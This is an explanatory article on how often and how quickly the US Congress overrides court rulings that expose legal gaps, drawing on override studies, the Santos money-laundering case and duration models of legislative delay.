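# How Quickly Legislatures Close Legal Gaps That New Technologies Expose

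## How a court ruling exposes a gap and what a legislature can do about it

A legal gap is harmful conduct that existing law, as a court reads it, does not forbid or does not remedy. New technologies expose such gaps because legislators write statutes with the conduct of their own day in mind. Someone later uses a new technology to do harm, a prosecutor or a victim goes to court, and the judges conclude that the statute does not cover what happened. The legislature can then do nothing or pass a patch, a statute that closes the gap after it has been exposed.

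With each new technology, including artificial intelligence, governments choose whether to regulate before it does damage or wait and correct the law afterwards. The risk of waiting depends on whether and how quickly legislatures correct the law, whether the corrections work, and whether the harm can be undone. Most of the systematic research on how often and how quickly legislatures act concerns the US Congress and the US Supreme Court, and much of the vocabulary comes from the US too.

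### The steps and the time between them

Somebody suffers a harm, and a prosecutor brings charges or the victim sues. A court rules that the law does not cover the conduct. A legislator introduces a bill, the legislature enacts it, and the new law takes effect. Later, a prosecutor or plaintiff uses it for the first time.

These steps define three intervals. The time before the ruling runs from the harm to the court's decision. The response delay runs from the decision to the enactment of the patch. The time until the patch takes effect runs from enactment to the day the new rule applies. This last interval can be zero, or many months if the legislature sets a later date.

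Most studies measure only the response delay because its start and end dates are easy to look up. The largest, *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014), recorded the years between each Supreme Court decision and the statute that displaced it, with a median between four and five. The response delay leaves out much of what victims live through, since trials and appeals take years. A prosecutor who expects to lose may not bring the case, and then the gap stays open because no ruling exposes it.

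### What counts as an override

An override is a statute that changes the result of a court's interpretation of an earlier statute, or its consequences for later cases. Christiansen and Eskridge apply a three-part test, and a statute that meets any one part counts:

1. Congress completely overrules the court's holding, as a later court would overrule a precedent it thought unsatisfactory.
2. Congress changes the result in some material way, so that the same case would now come out differently.
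3. Congress leaves the result of that case alone but changes how courts will decide later ones.

The snail darter litigation shows why the test has to be this wide. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Endangered Species Act barred completion of a dam that threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress amended the Act the same year, but the amendment did not save the dam, so Congress passed a second override for that dam alone. Both statutes overrode the decision, though only the second helped the party that had lost.

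Overrides and patches overlap but are not the same. Some overrides narrow the law. In 1996, for example, Congress overrode a series of decisions to make it harder for prisoners to challenge their convictions. A patch may respond to a ruling by a state court or a federal trial court, or to a failed prosecution that no appeals court reviewed, and a count of Supreme Court overrides includes none of these.

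Several other responses can be mistaken for overrides. The most common is codification, in which Congress writes the court's reading into the statute without changing how cases are decided. Congress did this in 1967 with a Supreme Court ruling on conscientious objectors to the military draft.

Legislatures have to respond differently to constitutional rulings, because an ordinary statute cannot reverse a court's holding that the Constitution forbids a law. Legislators can redraft the law within the limits the court has set or seek a constitutional amendment, which is how the United States got its income tax after the Supreme Court struck one down in 1895. Christiansen and Eskridge also exclude rulings that rest purely on common law, the body of rules that judges develop.

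A government agency can sometimes change the rule without Congress. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that an agency could adopt its own reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even where a court had earlier read it another way. Christiansen and Eskridge expected agencies to rely on this power as Congress grew less productive, but the Court has since weakened it. The 2005 decision depended on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies on ambiguous statutes, and the Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Agencies can still write rules where Congress has given them the authority, but they have far less room to adopt a reading that a court has rejected.

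Congress can also close a gap for one party and leave it open for another. After the Supreme Court held in 1994 that investors could not sue people who aid and abet securities fraud, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to pursue them but did not restore private suits. Christiansen and Eskridge did not count this change as an override.

### Restorative, clarifying and policy-updating overrides

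Christiansen and Eskridge sorted overrides by the reason that supporters gave in committee hearings and reports.

In a restorative override, Congress maintains that the court misread the law and restores what it believes the law meant. For example, the Supreme Court had held that an employer's benefits plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex, and Congress rejected that reading in the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978. About a fifth of the overridden decisions are of this kind, mostly in civil rights, and they get most of the press attention.

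A policy-updating override replaces an old rule because circumstances or policy have changed, without faulting the court. About two-thirds of overrides are of this kind, including most of those that respond to Supreme Court rulings on new technology. In the Copyright Act of 1976, for example, Congress replaced the Court's rulings on cable television, which were based on a 1909 statute.

A clarifying override settles confusion or supplies a missing detail. Fewer than one in ten overrides have this as their main justification.

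The sorting relies on legislators' stated reasons, and the two scholars concede that some of their coding was subjective. A member of Congress who wants a vote to attract little attention has good reason to call a change a clarification. The distinction is still useful because Congress tends to pass restorative overrides, which respond to rulings that angered it, sooner than routine updates to the law.

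### Why a patch seldom reaches back

A legislature cannot close a gap in criminal law retroactively. The Ex Post Facto Clause of the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish an act that was not a crime when the person did it, and a parallel clause applies the same rule to the states. The defendant whose case exposes the gap therefore benefits from it, as does anyone else who did the same thing before the new law took effect.

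A civil patch can be retroactive, applying to conduct from before its passage, but it usually is not. The leading example is the Supreme Court's decision in *Rivers v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1994). Two garage mechanics sued their employer in 1986 under a civil rights law of 1866, claiming that it had fired them because of their race. Before their trial, the Supreme Court decided *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), which read the 1866 law so narrowly that it did not cover dismissals. Congress overrode *Patterson* in 1991. The mechanics argued that the override restored the law as everyone had understood it when they lost their jobs, and that their employer could hardly claim surprise, since the appeals court for their region had allowed such suits at the time.

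The Court admitted the "equitable appeal" of the mechanics' argument but ruled against them. Congress may make a civil override retroactive, within broad constitutional limits, but its intent to do so "must clearly appear". An earlier version of the bill had the clause the mechanics needed, which applied the change to every proceeding pending on or after the date of *Patterson*. The President vetoed that bill in 1990, and the version that became law the next year had no such clause.

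In the Supreme Court's account, a judicial ruling declares what a statute has meant since it became law, rather than changing it. A gap that a ruling exposes has therefore existed since the statute was enacted, but the amendment that closes it normally applies only going forward. Congress can try to legislate retroactively, but it faces a limit with finished cases. In 1991 it told courts to reinstate securities suits that they had already dismissed for good, and the Supreme Court struck the instruction down in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm, Inc.* (1995).

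### A worked example: *United States v. Santos*

The case involves no new technology, only an illegal lottery, but its dates are unusually clean.

Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery in Indiana from the 1970s until 1994. He used the takings to pay his winners and his runners, who collected the bets. Federal prosecutors charged him with running an illegal gambling business and with money laundering, on the theory that these payments used the "proceeds" of crime to promote more crime. He received 60 months in prison for the gambling conviction and 210 months for the laundering conviction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Santos* (2009).

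Congress had never defined "proceeds" in the federal money-laundering statute. Paying the winner of an illegal lottery was laundering if the word meant gross receipts but not if it meant profits, because money spent on expenses is not profit. In *United States v. Santos* (2008), four Supreme Court justices found that either meaning fitted the statute and applied the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. *United States v. Santos* (2008), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, treated this as a revival of the rule, which judges had given little weight for decades.

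Justice Stevens cast the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He thought "proceeds" could mean profits when the crime was running a lottery and perhaps gross receipts for some other crimes. No other justice accepted this position, so the decision settled the case without giving lower courts a clear rule. The four dissenters warned that prosecutors would now have to work through a criminal's accounts before they could convict him.

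Congress responded in the Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009 by defining "proceeds" to include "the gross receipts" of the unlawful activity.

| Date | Step | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s to 1994 | Santos runs the lottery | |
| June 2, 2008 | The Supreme Court rules that "proceeds" means profits in his case | Time before the ruling: about 14 years from the end of the lottery |
| February 5, 2009 | Senator Patrick Leahy introduces the bill | |
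| April 28, 2009 | The Senate passes it | |
| May 6, 2009 | The House passes an amended version | |
| May 19, 2009 | The House accepts the final text | |
| May 20, 2009 | The President signs it | Response delay: 352 days |
| May 20, 2009 | The new definition takes effect | Time until the patch takes effect: none |

The response took under a year, which is quick by the usual measure, but that delay is only a small part of the whole timeline. Its length also depends on which ruling is chosen as the starting point. The Supreme Court was affirming an appeals court that had read "proceeds" as net income since *United States v. Scialabba* (2002), so the gap had already been visible in that court's region for about six years.

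Two-thirds of the delay passed before the bill was introduced, and it then became law in 104 days. It mainly addressed mortgage and securities fraud after the financial crisis, and a few lines in it fixed *Santos*. A separate bill by Senator Evan Bayh would have made the same fix on its own. In *Overrides*, a response to Christiansen and Eskridge, Nourse (2014) argues that an override requires Congress to be paying attention and the proposal to have enough support across party lines to survive the Senate. The financial crisis probably secured Congress's attention.

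Christiansen and Eskridge class this as a clarifying override because the Court had left no majority opinion to follow. The override also gave prosecutors back nearly everything they had lost. Justice Stevens had voted as he did out of worry that prosecutors could turn one gambling offense into two. Congress addressed that worry only with a non-binding statement that prosecutors should obtain senior approval before bringing such overlapping charges.

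The case law database of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) notes that the new definition does not apply retroactively. But the *Santos* ruling gave people with old convictions an argument for challenging them. In *Abuhouran v. Melloney*, two brothers involved in a series of bank frauds asked a federal district court to throw out their money-laundering convictions based on *Santos*.

In the same Act, Congress did try to make a change retroactive. A week after *Santos*, the Supreme Court had narrowed the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government, in *Allison Engine*. Congress overrode that decision too, under a heading that referred to "the original intent of the law", and backdated the change to June 7, 2008. That was two days before the ruling, as the National Law Review's *Newly Amended False Claims Act Beginning to Stir Trouble* points out. The backdating covered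 all "claims" pending on that date.

Under this statute, however, a "claim" is a demand for payment, and a neighboring clause of the Act used the word "cases" for lawsuits. The trial court therefore held that the change did not help the whistleblowers in *Allison Engine*, and that applying it to them would violate the Ex Post Facto Clause, which can block a civil law whose purpose or effect is punitive. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court above it, reversed on both points in *Sanders v. Allison Engine* (2013). Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Cert Denial Allows Circuit Split Regarding Retroactivity* (2013) counted three appeals courts on the Sixth Circuit's side of the wording question and two against. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question. The dispute over the wording lasted four years, in a suit that began in 1995.

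### What the evidence can measure

Counts of overrides measure how often Congress changes Supreme Court decisions. Nourse's main criticism is that they cover only that Court. It picks its own cases, which tend to be important and visible, and she expects the override rate would fall sharply if scholars included every federal decision. This seriously limits the counts' usefulness for studying new technologies, because many of the rulings that expose a gap come from lower courts and state courts.

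Duration models follow court decisions year by year, including those Congress has not yet touched, and estimate the chance of an override. The better models estimate separately whether an override ever happens and how long it takes if it does. Research on party conflict examines what changes those odds, using theories of which lawmakers can block a bill and records of what Congress passed under different degrees of polarization.

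Case histories from earlier technologies are the only source that covers the whole sequence, from the harm to the first use of the new law. Their weakness is the opposite of the counts', because people write up the gaps that became famous, and gaps that nobody closed or noticed leave little evidence. The record on AI since 2019 is current and covers many legislatures, but it is short, and a gap that is still open may mean that the legislature failed or only that a bill has not passed yet. Prosecution figures, court challenges and studies of behavior after enactment help show whether a new law did any good, which can't be judged from the date it was signed.

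## How often Congress overrides court decisions

Until 1991, most law professors and political scientists assumed that Congress rarely overrode the Supreme Court's interpretations of statutes. The law professor William Eskridge tested that assumption in *Overriding Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions* (1991). He and his research assistants searched House and Senate committee reports, which explain bills to the full chamber, for references to Supreme Court decisions on statutes. They counted a decision as overridden only if the final act changed the point of law or the result. They found that Congress had overridden 121 decisions between 1967 and 1990, more than scholars had expected.

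*End of the Dialogue* (Hasen, 2013) used the same method and found that Congress overrode an average of 12 decisions in each two-year term from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 from 1991 to 2000, and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. The Court was also deciding fewer statutory cases by then, but that number fell much more slowly. A drop in the total amount of legislation does not seem to explain the decline in overrides either.

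Christiansen and Eskridge added a second way of searching. The legal database Westlaw tracks what later courts and agencies write about each decision, and it flags a decision as "superseded by statute" when one of them treats it that way. The two scholars looked up every Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010 and read the statutes behind the flags. About half of these leads turned out not to be overrides. The rest, together with the committee reports, gave them 286 overrides of 275 decisions between 1967 and 2011. (Congress sometimes overrode the same decision twice, as it did with the snail darter ruling.)

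In this count, overrides peaked in the 1990s, with 104 in that decade and 28 in the 2000s. Congress overrode 86 decisions between 1991 and 1999, an average of more than twenty per two-year term, and overrides declined only after 1998. Every Congress up to 2011 still overrode at least three.

A few very large statutes account for much of this pattern. The 286 overrides came from 166 statutes, 120 of which overrode a single decision. Three statutes together overrode 36 decisions: the Bankruptcy Reform Act of 1978, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and a 1996 law, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which cut back prisoners' right to challenge their convictions in federal court. The 1991 and 1996 acts account for 26 of the 86 decisions overridden in the peak years. The count therefore depends much more on whether Congress is rewriting a whole field of law than on how many laws it passes.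 For example, the Congress of 1995–96 overrode more decisions than any other in the study but passed the fewest laws.

### The dispute over "conscious" overrides

For the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Hasen listed 35 overrides. Christiansen and Eskridge listed more than 100. They attributed the difference to Hasen's method of searching committee reports, which discussed court decisions much less after 1990.

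Buatti and Hasen (2015), in *Conscious Congressional Overriding of the Supreme Court, Gridlock, and Partisan Politics*, gave a different explanation. They argued that the larger count mixes statutes in which Congress knew it was changing a Supreme Court decision with statutes that changed one without anybody in Congress noticing. They wanted to count only the "conscious" overrides, as Eskridge had said he was doing in 1991, because only those show how Congress responds to the Court. They denied that committee reports had become a worse guide, but they agreed that the Westlaw search was a much better way of finding conscious overrides, and it led them to add 25 to Hasen's list for 1991–2012.

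Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo answered in *The Conscious Congress* that a statute binds the courts whether or not its drafters had a particular case in mind. They also doubted that anyone can tell which overrides were conscious. Congress has several hundred members, and a sponsor who wants to avoid a fight has good reason not to mention the Court. In 1995 Congress passed a statute headed "Reversal of Adams Fruit Company, Inc. v. Barrett", but the committee reports did not analyze that case. In 2005 Congress reversed *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), which had let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention in federal court, and the committee reports did not analyze that case either.

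They then recoded their own data using the stricter test. Since the 1991 Act, committee reports had analyzed the overridden decision in 62 cases, nearly twice as many as Hasen had found in total. They considered 62 a minimum, because six of the overrides on Hasen's own list would fail the same test. On this test the 1990s were no longer the high point, but overrides did not collapse after 1991. Congress averaged nearly thirteen of them per two-year term between 1993 and 1998, and only the Congresses of 1975–78 passed more.

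The larger count is the better measure of how much of the Court's reading of federal law survives. For legal gaps, the question is whether a ruling prompts lawmakers to act, so the narrower count is more useful. Even the narrower count overstates how often that happens, because it includes planned revisions of old law in which the committee discussed a decision that had stood for decades.

Both sides agree that overrides have fallen sharply in this century and that the fall is bad for American government, and both thought a revival was unlikely soon. They date the start of the fall seven years apart and disagree about its cause. Hasen attributes it to party polarization, while Christiansen and his colleagues attribute it mainly to a change in the subjects Congress takes up.

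Some of the decline may result from how overrides are counted. Westlaw relies mostly on later documents to identify rulings that statutes have displaced, and for overrides since 1987 the first such document appeared, on average, almost four years after enactment. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration the power over tobacco that the Supreme Court had denied it in 2000, but Westlaw still had not flagged the ruling in mid-2014. Christiansen and Eskridge expected later flags to reveal a few more overrides, but far too few to match the 1990s.

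### Overrides since 2011

Buatti and Hasen found that the decline in overrides continued through 2014. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Court narrowed employers' liability for harassment by supervisors, and Justice Ginsburg's dissent asked Congress to correct the ruling. Christiansen and Eskridge thought the ruling ought to be vulnerable to an override. They wrote that if Congress failed to override it within the decade, that would support the view that the downturn was a long-term trend. Congress did not override *Vance*, and it did not pass the bill that Senate Democrats introduced to reverse *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), which let some companies with religious objections leave contraception out of their employees' health insurance.

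Congress still overrides decisions, though. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014) the Court limited what a man convicted of possessing images of child sexual abuse owed to a victim whose pictures had spread across the internet. Within weeks, senators introduced a bill to override the ruling, and in 2018 Congress set a minimum payment of $3,000 for each defendant. *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017) gave the securities regulator only five years to recover a wrongdoer's profits. In a defense bill that became law at the start of 2021, Congress doubled that period for intentional fraud. In 2022 Congress let employees with sexual harassment claims go to court even if they had signed arbitration agreements that the Court would have enforced.

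*Paroline* is the most instructive of these cases for new technology. The restitution statute dated from 1994, and its drafters had not pictured thousands of strangers sharing one child's images, each causing a small part of the harm. These examples can't show how often Congress overrides rulings without a count of the rulings it left alone.

### What share of rulings Congress overrides

Christiansen and Eskridge compared their overridden decisions with 1,014 statutory decisions from 1984 to 2006 that Connor Raso and Eskridge had coded for an earlier study. That set includes more than 90 percent of the Court's statutory cases in those years, so the full number was about 1,100, or just under fifty a year. At that rate, the Court would have decided about 2,200 statutory cases between 1967 and 2011, and the 275 overridden decisions would be about one in eight of them.

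The true share is probably nearer one in ten, because the Court heard more cases a year in the 1970s and early 1980s than it did later, and some of the 275 decisions are much older than 1967, including one from 1806. By the same rough arithmetic, overrides equaled about 20 percent of statutory rulings in the 1990s and about 6 percent in the 2000s.

Congress almost certainly overrides a far smaller share of federal appeals court decisions. These courts decide tens of thousands of cases a year, and nobody in Congress hears about most of them. Lawmakers can also reasonably wait, because another appeals court may disagree and the Supreme Court may settle the matter. In the money-laundering case described in the previous section, Congress acted only after the Supreme Court had ruled. The chance that Congress will close a gap exposed only by a lower court is therefore well below one in ten.

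The override rate looks much higher for constitutional rulings than for statutory ones. Emenaker's *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides* reports that the Supreme Court struck down 41 federal acts under Chief Justice William Rehnquist (1986–2005), and that Congress later overrode, at least in part, the rulings on 12 of them (29.3 percent). This does not show that Congress answers constitutional rulings three times as readily as statutory ones.

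Emenaker started from acts that the Court had struck down, so in every case Congress had lost a law it had chosen to pass. Most statutory rulings leave the law in force and settle the meaning of one disputed phrase. An override also means something different for a struck-down act, because Congress has to redraft the law to get around the Court's objection, and Emenaker included partial replacements. With only 41 acts, two or three borderline cases would change the percentage noticeably.

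Neither figure describes the rulings that matter most for new technology, in which a court finds that an old statute does not reach a new kind of harm. Such a ruling takes away nothing Congress enacted, so Congress will override it only if it wants a broader law than the one it has.

### Which rulings attract overrides

Christiansen and Eskridge compared the features of overridden decisions with those of statutory decisions in general. The first two columns below show their figures, rounded. The last column converts these into the chance that Congress overrides a ruling with that feature, assuming it overrides one in ten statutory rulings overall.

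| Feature of the ruling | Share of overridden rulings | Share of comparison rulings | Implied chance of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority or concurring justice explicitly invites Congress to act | 20% | 2% | about 50% |
| Court rejects the federal government's reading | about 50% | about 30% | about 17% |
| Close vote (five or six justices in the majority, or no majority) | 49% | 40% | about 12% |
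| Unanimous vote | 28% | 35% | about 8% |

Of these features, an invitation from the justices to change the law is by far the most strongly associated with an override. The best-known invitation came in the snail darter case, where the majority applied the Endangered Species Act as written and all but begged Congress to change it. The invitation itself probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because justices tend to issue one when they think the result is bad policy, and Congress may well agree or may already be dealing with the subject. The two scholars do not claim that any of these features causes overrides.

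A divided Court only slightly raises the odds that Congress will override an ordinary ruling. Close votes are more common among restorative overrides, at 63 percent.

A loss for the federal government matters more, partly because the government knows how to get laws changed. The Justice Department or another agency played a visible part in 70 percent of the overrides in the study, and its view prevailed in three-quarters of those. Agencies notice the ruling, help committee staff draft a correction and lobby for it. People without such an ally do worse. All fifteen overrides on habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners challenge their detention in federal court, went against the prisoners, and very few overrides helped the poor. But women, racial minorities and disabled people did better in Congress than they had at the Court.

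More than four in ten overridden decisions relied heavily on how a word is used elsewhere in the same statute, compared with one in ten statutory decisions generally. Only invitations showed a wider gap in the study. The two scholars suspect that the Court turns to such arguments when it lacks better evidence of what Congress meant. But the overridden decisions also relied more on legislative history, the statute's purpose and precedent, which the scholars think suggests that the cases were harder than average. The difference could equally reflect more thorough coding in this study than in the comparison set.

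Interest-group attention, measured by the number of outside briefs, made no difference to whether Congress overrode a decision. Overridden decisions attracted 3.5 briefs on average, and so did the comparison group once the scholars adjusted for the growth in such briefs over time.

*The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* (Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford, 2014) argues that Congress is more likely to override a ruling the further that ruling is ideologically from the legislators whose votes decide whether a bill passes. Earlier studies could not detect this effect.

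Even a ruling with several of these features can stand if nobody in Congress takes it up. The federal pension law of 1974 is among the most litigated statutes in the country, and Christiansen and Eskridge describe the Court's decisions on it as impractical and inconsistent. Congress has left those decisions in place, probably because banks and unions offset each other's influence and no legislator has wanted to master the details.

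### Which subjects attract them

Court procedure and jurisdiction produced the most overrides, followed by civil rights, tax and bankruptcy. Criminal law and habeas corpus together made up almost 13 percent of overrides. In these fields courts do much of the work of applying the statute, and the losing party often has established contacts with a committee. A large majority of override bills go through the House and Senate Judiciary Committees. Bankruptcy and tax make up a far larger share of overrides than of the Court's docket, and business regulation a far smaller one.

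Criminal law is the encouraging area on this list for closing gaps that new technologies expose. When a prosecution fails because a statute does not cover what the defendant did, the ruling has two of the features that attract overrides: a loss for the government and a narrow reading of its powers. Few organized groups will defend the conduct, which also favors the government. In intellectual property, Congress has more often used overrides to cut back owners' rights than to extend them, so a copyright owner who loses a case over a new way of copying can't count on as much sympathy from Congress as a prosecutor can.

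Telecommunications ranks near the bottom among fields of law in how often Congress overrides court decisions. Christiansen and Eskridge found few telecommunications overrides in 45 years, and none in telecommunications, energy, transportation or environmental law between 1996 and 2011. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 did override two decisions. One of them, *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), had denied the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) the power to excuse long-distance companies from filing their rates. But the Act rewrote the whole field, and Congress passed no separate bill to fix either ruling.

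They offer two explanations. The first is that Congress may hesitate to change one clause of a complicated scheme for fear of how that will affect the rest. The second, which they find more convincing, is that the FCC could usually solve the problem itself. Agencies in technical fields won most of their cases because courts deferred to them, and after a loss they could often write a new rule that avoided the effect of the decision.

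On that second account, the FCC was closing gaps by regulation even though Congress overrode few decisions. That was a fair reading in 2014. Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, Congress is more likely to have to close such gaps itself, which it has seldom done in this field.

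## How long overrides take

When Congress overrides a Supreme Court decision, it does so within five years about half the time. In the 286 overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied, the median time between decision and statute was 4.64 years and the mean was 11.39 years.

| When Congress passed the override | Number | Mean delay (years) | Median delay (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
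|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 68 | 10.76 | 3.81 | 17.59 |
| 1980s | 75 | 10.50 | 4.44 | 15.74 |
| 1990s | 104 | 9.28 | 4.69 | 11.53 |
| 2000s | 28 | 20.93 | 7.84 | 42.44 |
| All years, 1967–2011 | 286 | 11.39 | 4.64 | 19.32 |

### Why the mean is so much longer than the median

A few very old rulings raise the mean time to override. The clearest case is the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, which moved many large class actions from state to federal courts. It overrode five Supreme Court decisions, among them *Strawbridge v. Curtiss* (1806) and *Chapman v. Barney* (1889). Both concerned when the parties to a lawsuit count as citizens of different states, which can qualify a case for federal court.

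Those two delays were about 199 and 116 years, together more than half of all the years of delay in the row for the 2000s. Without them, the mean for that decade would drop from 20.93 years to roughly ten, in line with the other decades. The median would hardly change, because it doesn't depend on how long the longest delays are.

Across the whole study, the median override took 4.64 years and the mean was 11.39 years, so the slower half must have averaged at least 18 years.

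The 199-year delay for *Strawbridge* measures how old the rule was when policy changed, not how long Congress spent trying to reverse it. For most of that time lawmakers were content with the rule or never thought about it. The age of the rulings is also a poor measure of how fast Congress can react in a planned rewrite of an old field of law, such as the Bankruptcy Reform Act of 1978, which replaced an 1898 statute and overrode ten decisions.

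Overrides that Congress meant mainly to correct a bad interpretation came much sooner, after a mean of four years and a median of slightly under two and a half. They include the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which overrode eight decisions less than two and a half years old, and the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, which came about 20 months after the pay discrimination ruling it reversed. These restorative overrides are about a fifth of the total, which implies that the others averaged around 13 years.

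Most overrides of rulings on new technology are policy-updating, so the two-and-a-half-year figure is too short for them. The 13-year figure is probably too long, because it includes rulings that caused no problems for decades. A ruling that leaves a new harm without a remedy is more urgent to fix than an old rule about bankruptcy. The overall median of 4.64 years is a reasonable starting estimate for such a ruling, if Congress acts at all.

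The medians rise in every decade, and the last is by far the highest, which could mean Congress has slowed down. Policy-updating overrides, the slower kind, fell the most after 1998. Their decline should have shortened the typical delay, but the delay lengthened. Still, there were only 28 overrides in the 2000s, five of them from the Class Action Fairness Act, and one statute about old procedural rules can shift a median based on so few cases.

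Clusters like this weaken all the delay figures. The 286 delays come from 166 statutes, and rulings overridden by the same statute share an end date, so the delays are not independent observations. Christiansen and Eskridge also counted only the leading decision on each point of law and left out later decisions that applied it. When the Court ruled the same way more than once, they therefore measured the delay from the first ruling, though Congress may have reacted to a later one.

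### What the delay figures leave out

The table includes only rulings that Congress overrode, so its figures describe how long overrides took when they happened. Roughly nine in ten statutory rulings are never overridden, and a reader who wants to estimate the chance that Congress will override a particular ruling within a given time must count those too.

Some of the rulings that Congress has left in place are ones that somebody wanted it to change. The Intercept (2020) reviewed Supreme Court cases jointly with the American Prospect and found dozens of statutory rulings that Congress could overturn by rewording the statute, much as it had done for Lilly Ledbetter. The selection reflects the two magazines' own view of which rulings were wrong, but it shows that inaction by Congress does not always mean that everyone accepts the result or that a fix would be hard to draft.

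Recent rulings cause a separate problem because Congress has had less time to respond to them. The study by Christiansen and Eskridge ends in 2011, so it could include an override of a 1975 ruling that took up to 36 years, but an override of a 2009 ruling only if it took about two years or less. For rulings from the last years of the period, the data therefore include only fast overrides, because any slower ones had not happened yet. Sorting the data by the date of the ruling would give the false impression that Congress was speeding up.

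If a ruling has not been overridden when observation stops, statisticians call the case right-censored. The researcher knows only that the delay is longer than the time elapsed so far. The Supreme Court's rulings from the term that ended in the summer of 2026 are an example. The law professor Aziz Huq told Roll Call, for its article *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026), that the White House had done little to push Congress to respond to them by statute. The rulings were then at most months old. It would be a mistake to count them as permanently unanswered or to drop them from the data.

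Some overrides from the study's final years are probably missing too, whatever their delay, because Westlaw had not yet flagged them.

One remedy for censoring is to follow every ruling year by year, including those Congress has not overridden. Uribe and colleagues took all 5,484 decisions that the Supreme Court issued between 1946 and 1990 and created an entry for each decision in each year through 1990. Each of the 115,033 entries recorded whether Congress overrode the decision that year. A 1988 ruling that Congress had not overridden by 1990 therefore contributed three years without an override, instead of being dropped or treated as one that Congress would never override.

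Congress overrode 197 of these decisions, or 3.6 percent. This share is lower than the rate for statutory rulings because the data also include constitutional and common law decisions, and because the researchers relied on published legislative histories of federal laws, which miss some overrides. Across all the entries, there was about one override for every 580 years of combined waiting time.

An override becomes less likely as a ruling ages. Uribe and her colleagues estimate that each additional year lowers the odds by about 17 percent, at least in the early years. They note that Hettinger and Zorn had earlier found the same decline.

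Congress may override older rulings less often because businesses, agencies and lower courts have arranged their affairs around them and the people who were angry have moved on. Or a ruling's chance of being overridden may not change with age, and the rulings that remain may increasingly be ones Congress was never likely to override.

The second effect can be strong. Suppose Congress will eventually override 8 of every 100 rulings, and each of those 8 has a 15 percent chance of being overridden in any year, no matter how old it is. In the first year, Congress overrides about 1.2 percent of all the rulings. After ten years, fewer than 2 of the 8 remain, along with the 92 that Congress will never override. The average yearly chance of an override among the remaining rulings has then fallen by four-fifths, to about 0.25 percent, although the chance for each one has not changed.

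Uribe and her colleagues partly allowed for this by letting each ruling have its own baseline chance of an override, but their method still assumes that this chance is never zero. The alternative is to allow for a group of rulings that Congress will never override and to estimate its size.

### Separating whether from when

That alternative is the split-population duration model. Ordinary duration models estimate how long something takes to happen, such as the collapse of a government or the end of a war, and assume that it will eventually happen in every case. Bartels, in *Advances in Duration Modeling*, traces the split version to biostatistics and describes a well-known application to released prisoners. Some never return to prison, so a model that assumes they all will gives wrong estimates of how long it takes.

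Applied to court rulings, the model divides them into those that Congress will eventually override and those it never will. Nobody can tell in advance which group a ruling belongs to, so the model uses the share of rulings in each group, *p* for the first and 1 − *p* for the second.

Of the rulings that Congress eventually overrides, S₀(t) is the share not yet overridden *t* years after the decision. It starts at 1, falls toward 0 as Congress overrides the rulings, and equals one-half at the median delay.

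The share of all rulings still unanswered after *t* years, S(t), is the sum of the rulings that will never get an override and those that are still waiting for one:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p · S₀(t)

As time passes, the second term approaches zero and S(t) levels off at 1 − *p*. In an ordinary duration model, *p* equals 1, so the first term disappears and S(t) falls to zero.

Take *p* = 0.08 and a median delay of 4.64 years. Of 100 rulings, Congress will eventually override 8 and leave 92 alone. After 4.64 years half of the 8 have received their override, so S₀ is 0.5 and

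S(4.64) = 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96

Congress has answered 4 percent of the rulings. Readers who see only the median might think it has answered half.

The table below extends the example to other dates. It assumes a lognormal curve for S₀, a standard shape for delays with a few very long values, set to match the median and mean that Christiansen and Eskridge reported. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from data on individual rulings.

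| Years since the ruling | Share of eventual overrides still to come | Share of all rulings answered so far | Chance that a ruling still unanswered will ever be overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 4.64 | 50% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 28% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 14% | 6.9% | 1.2% |

The last column matters most to someone waiting for a particular gap to close. A new ruling has an 8 percent chance that Congress will eventually override it. After ten years without an override, that chance falls to about 2 percent.

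The example also shows how an ordinary duration model can mislead. Suppose a researcher sees Congress override 4 percent of rulings in the first 4.64 years and assumes that it will eventually override the rest at the same steady rate. The estimated median wait is then about 79 years, even though the few rulings that Congress overrides typically wait under five years and the rest are never overridden.

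Researchers estimate the model from both overridden and unanswered rulings. For a ruling that Congress overrode after *t* years, they calculate the probability that it belonged to the group that gets overrides and that its override came at that moment. For a ruling that is still unanswered, they use S(t), because the ruling may be permanent or may still be overridden. They then find the value of *p* and the shape of S₀ that make the whole record most probable. Going two years without an override is nearly as likely for a ruling that will eventually be overridden as for a permanent one, so a ruling that recent has little influence on the estimate of *p*.

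Researchers can also let *p* and S₀ vary with the features of each ruling, and Bartels stresses that the same feature can push them in different directions. For example, a ruling on an aging statute that everyone expects Congress to rewrite might be very likely to be overridden but also likely to wait a long time for it. An ordinary duration model would merge the two effects into one number, where they might cancel out.

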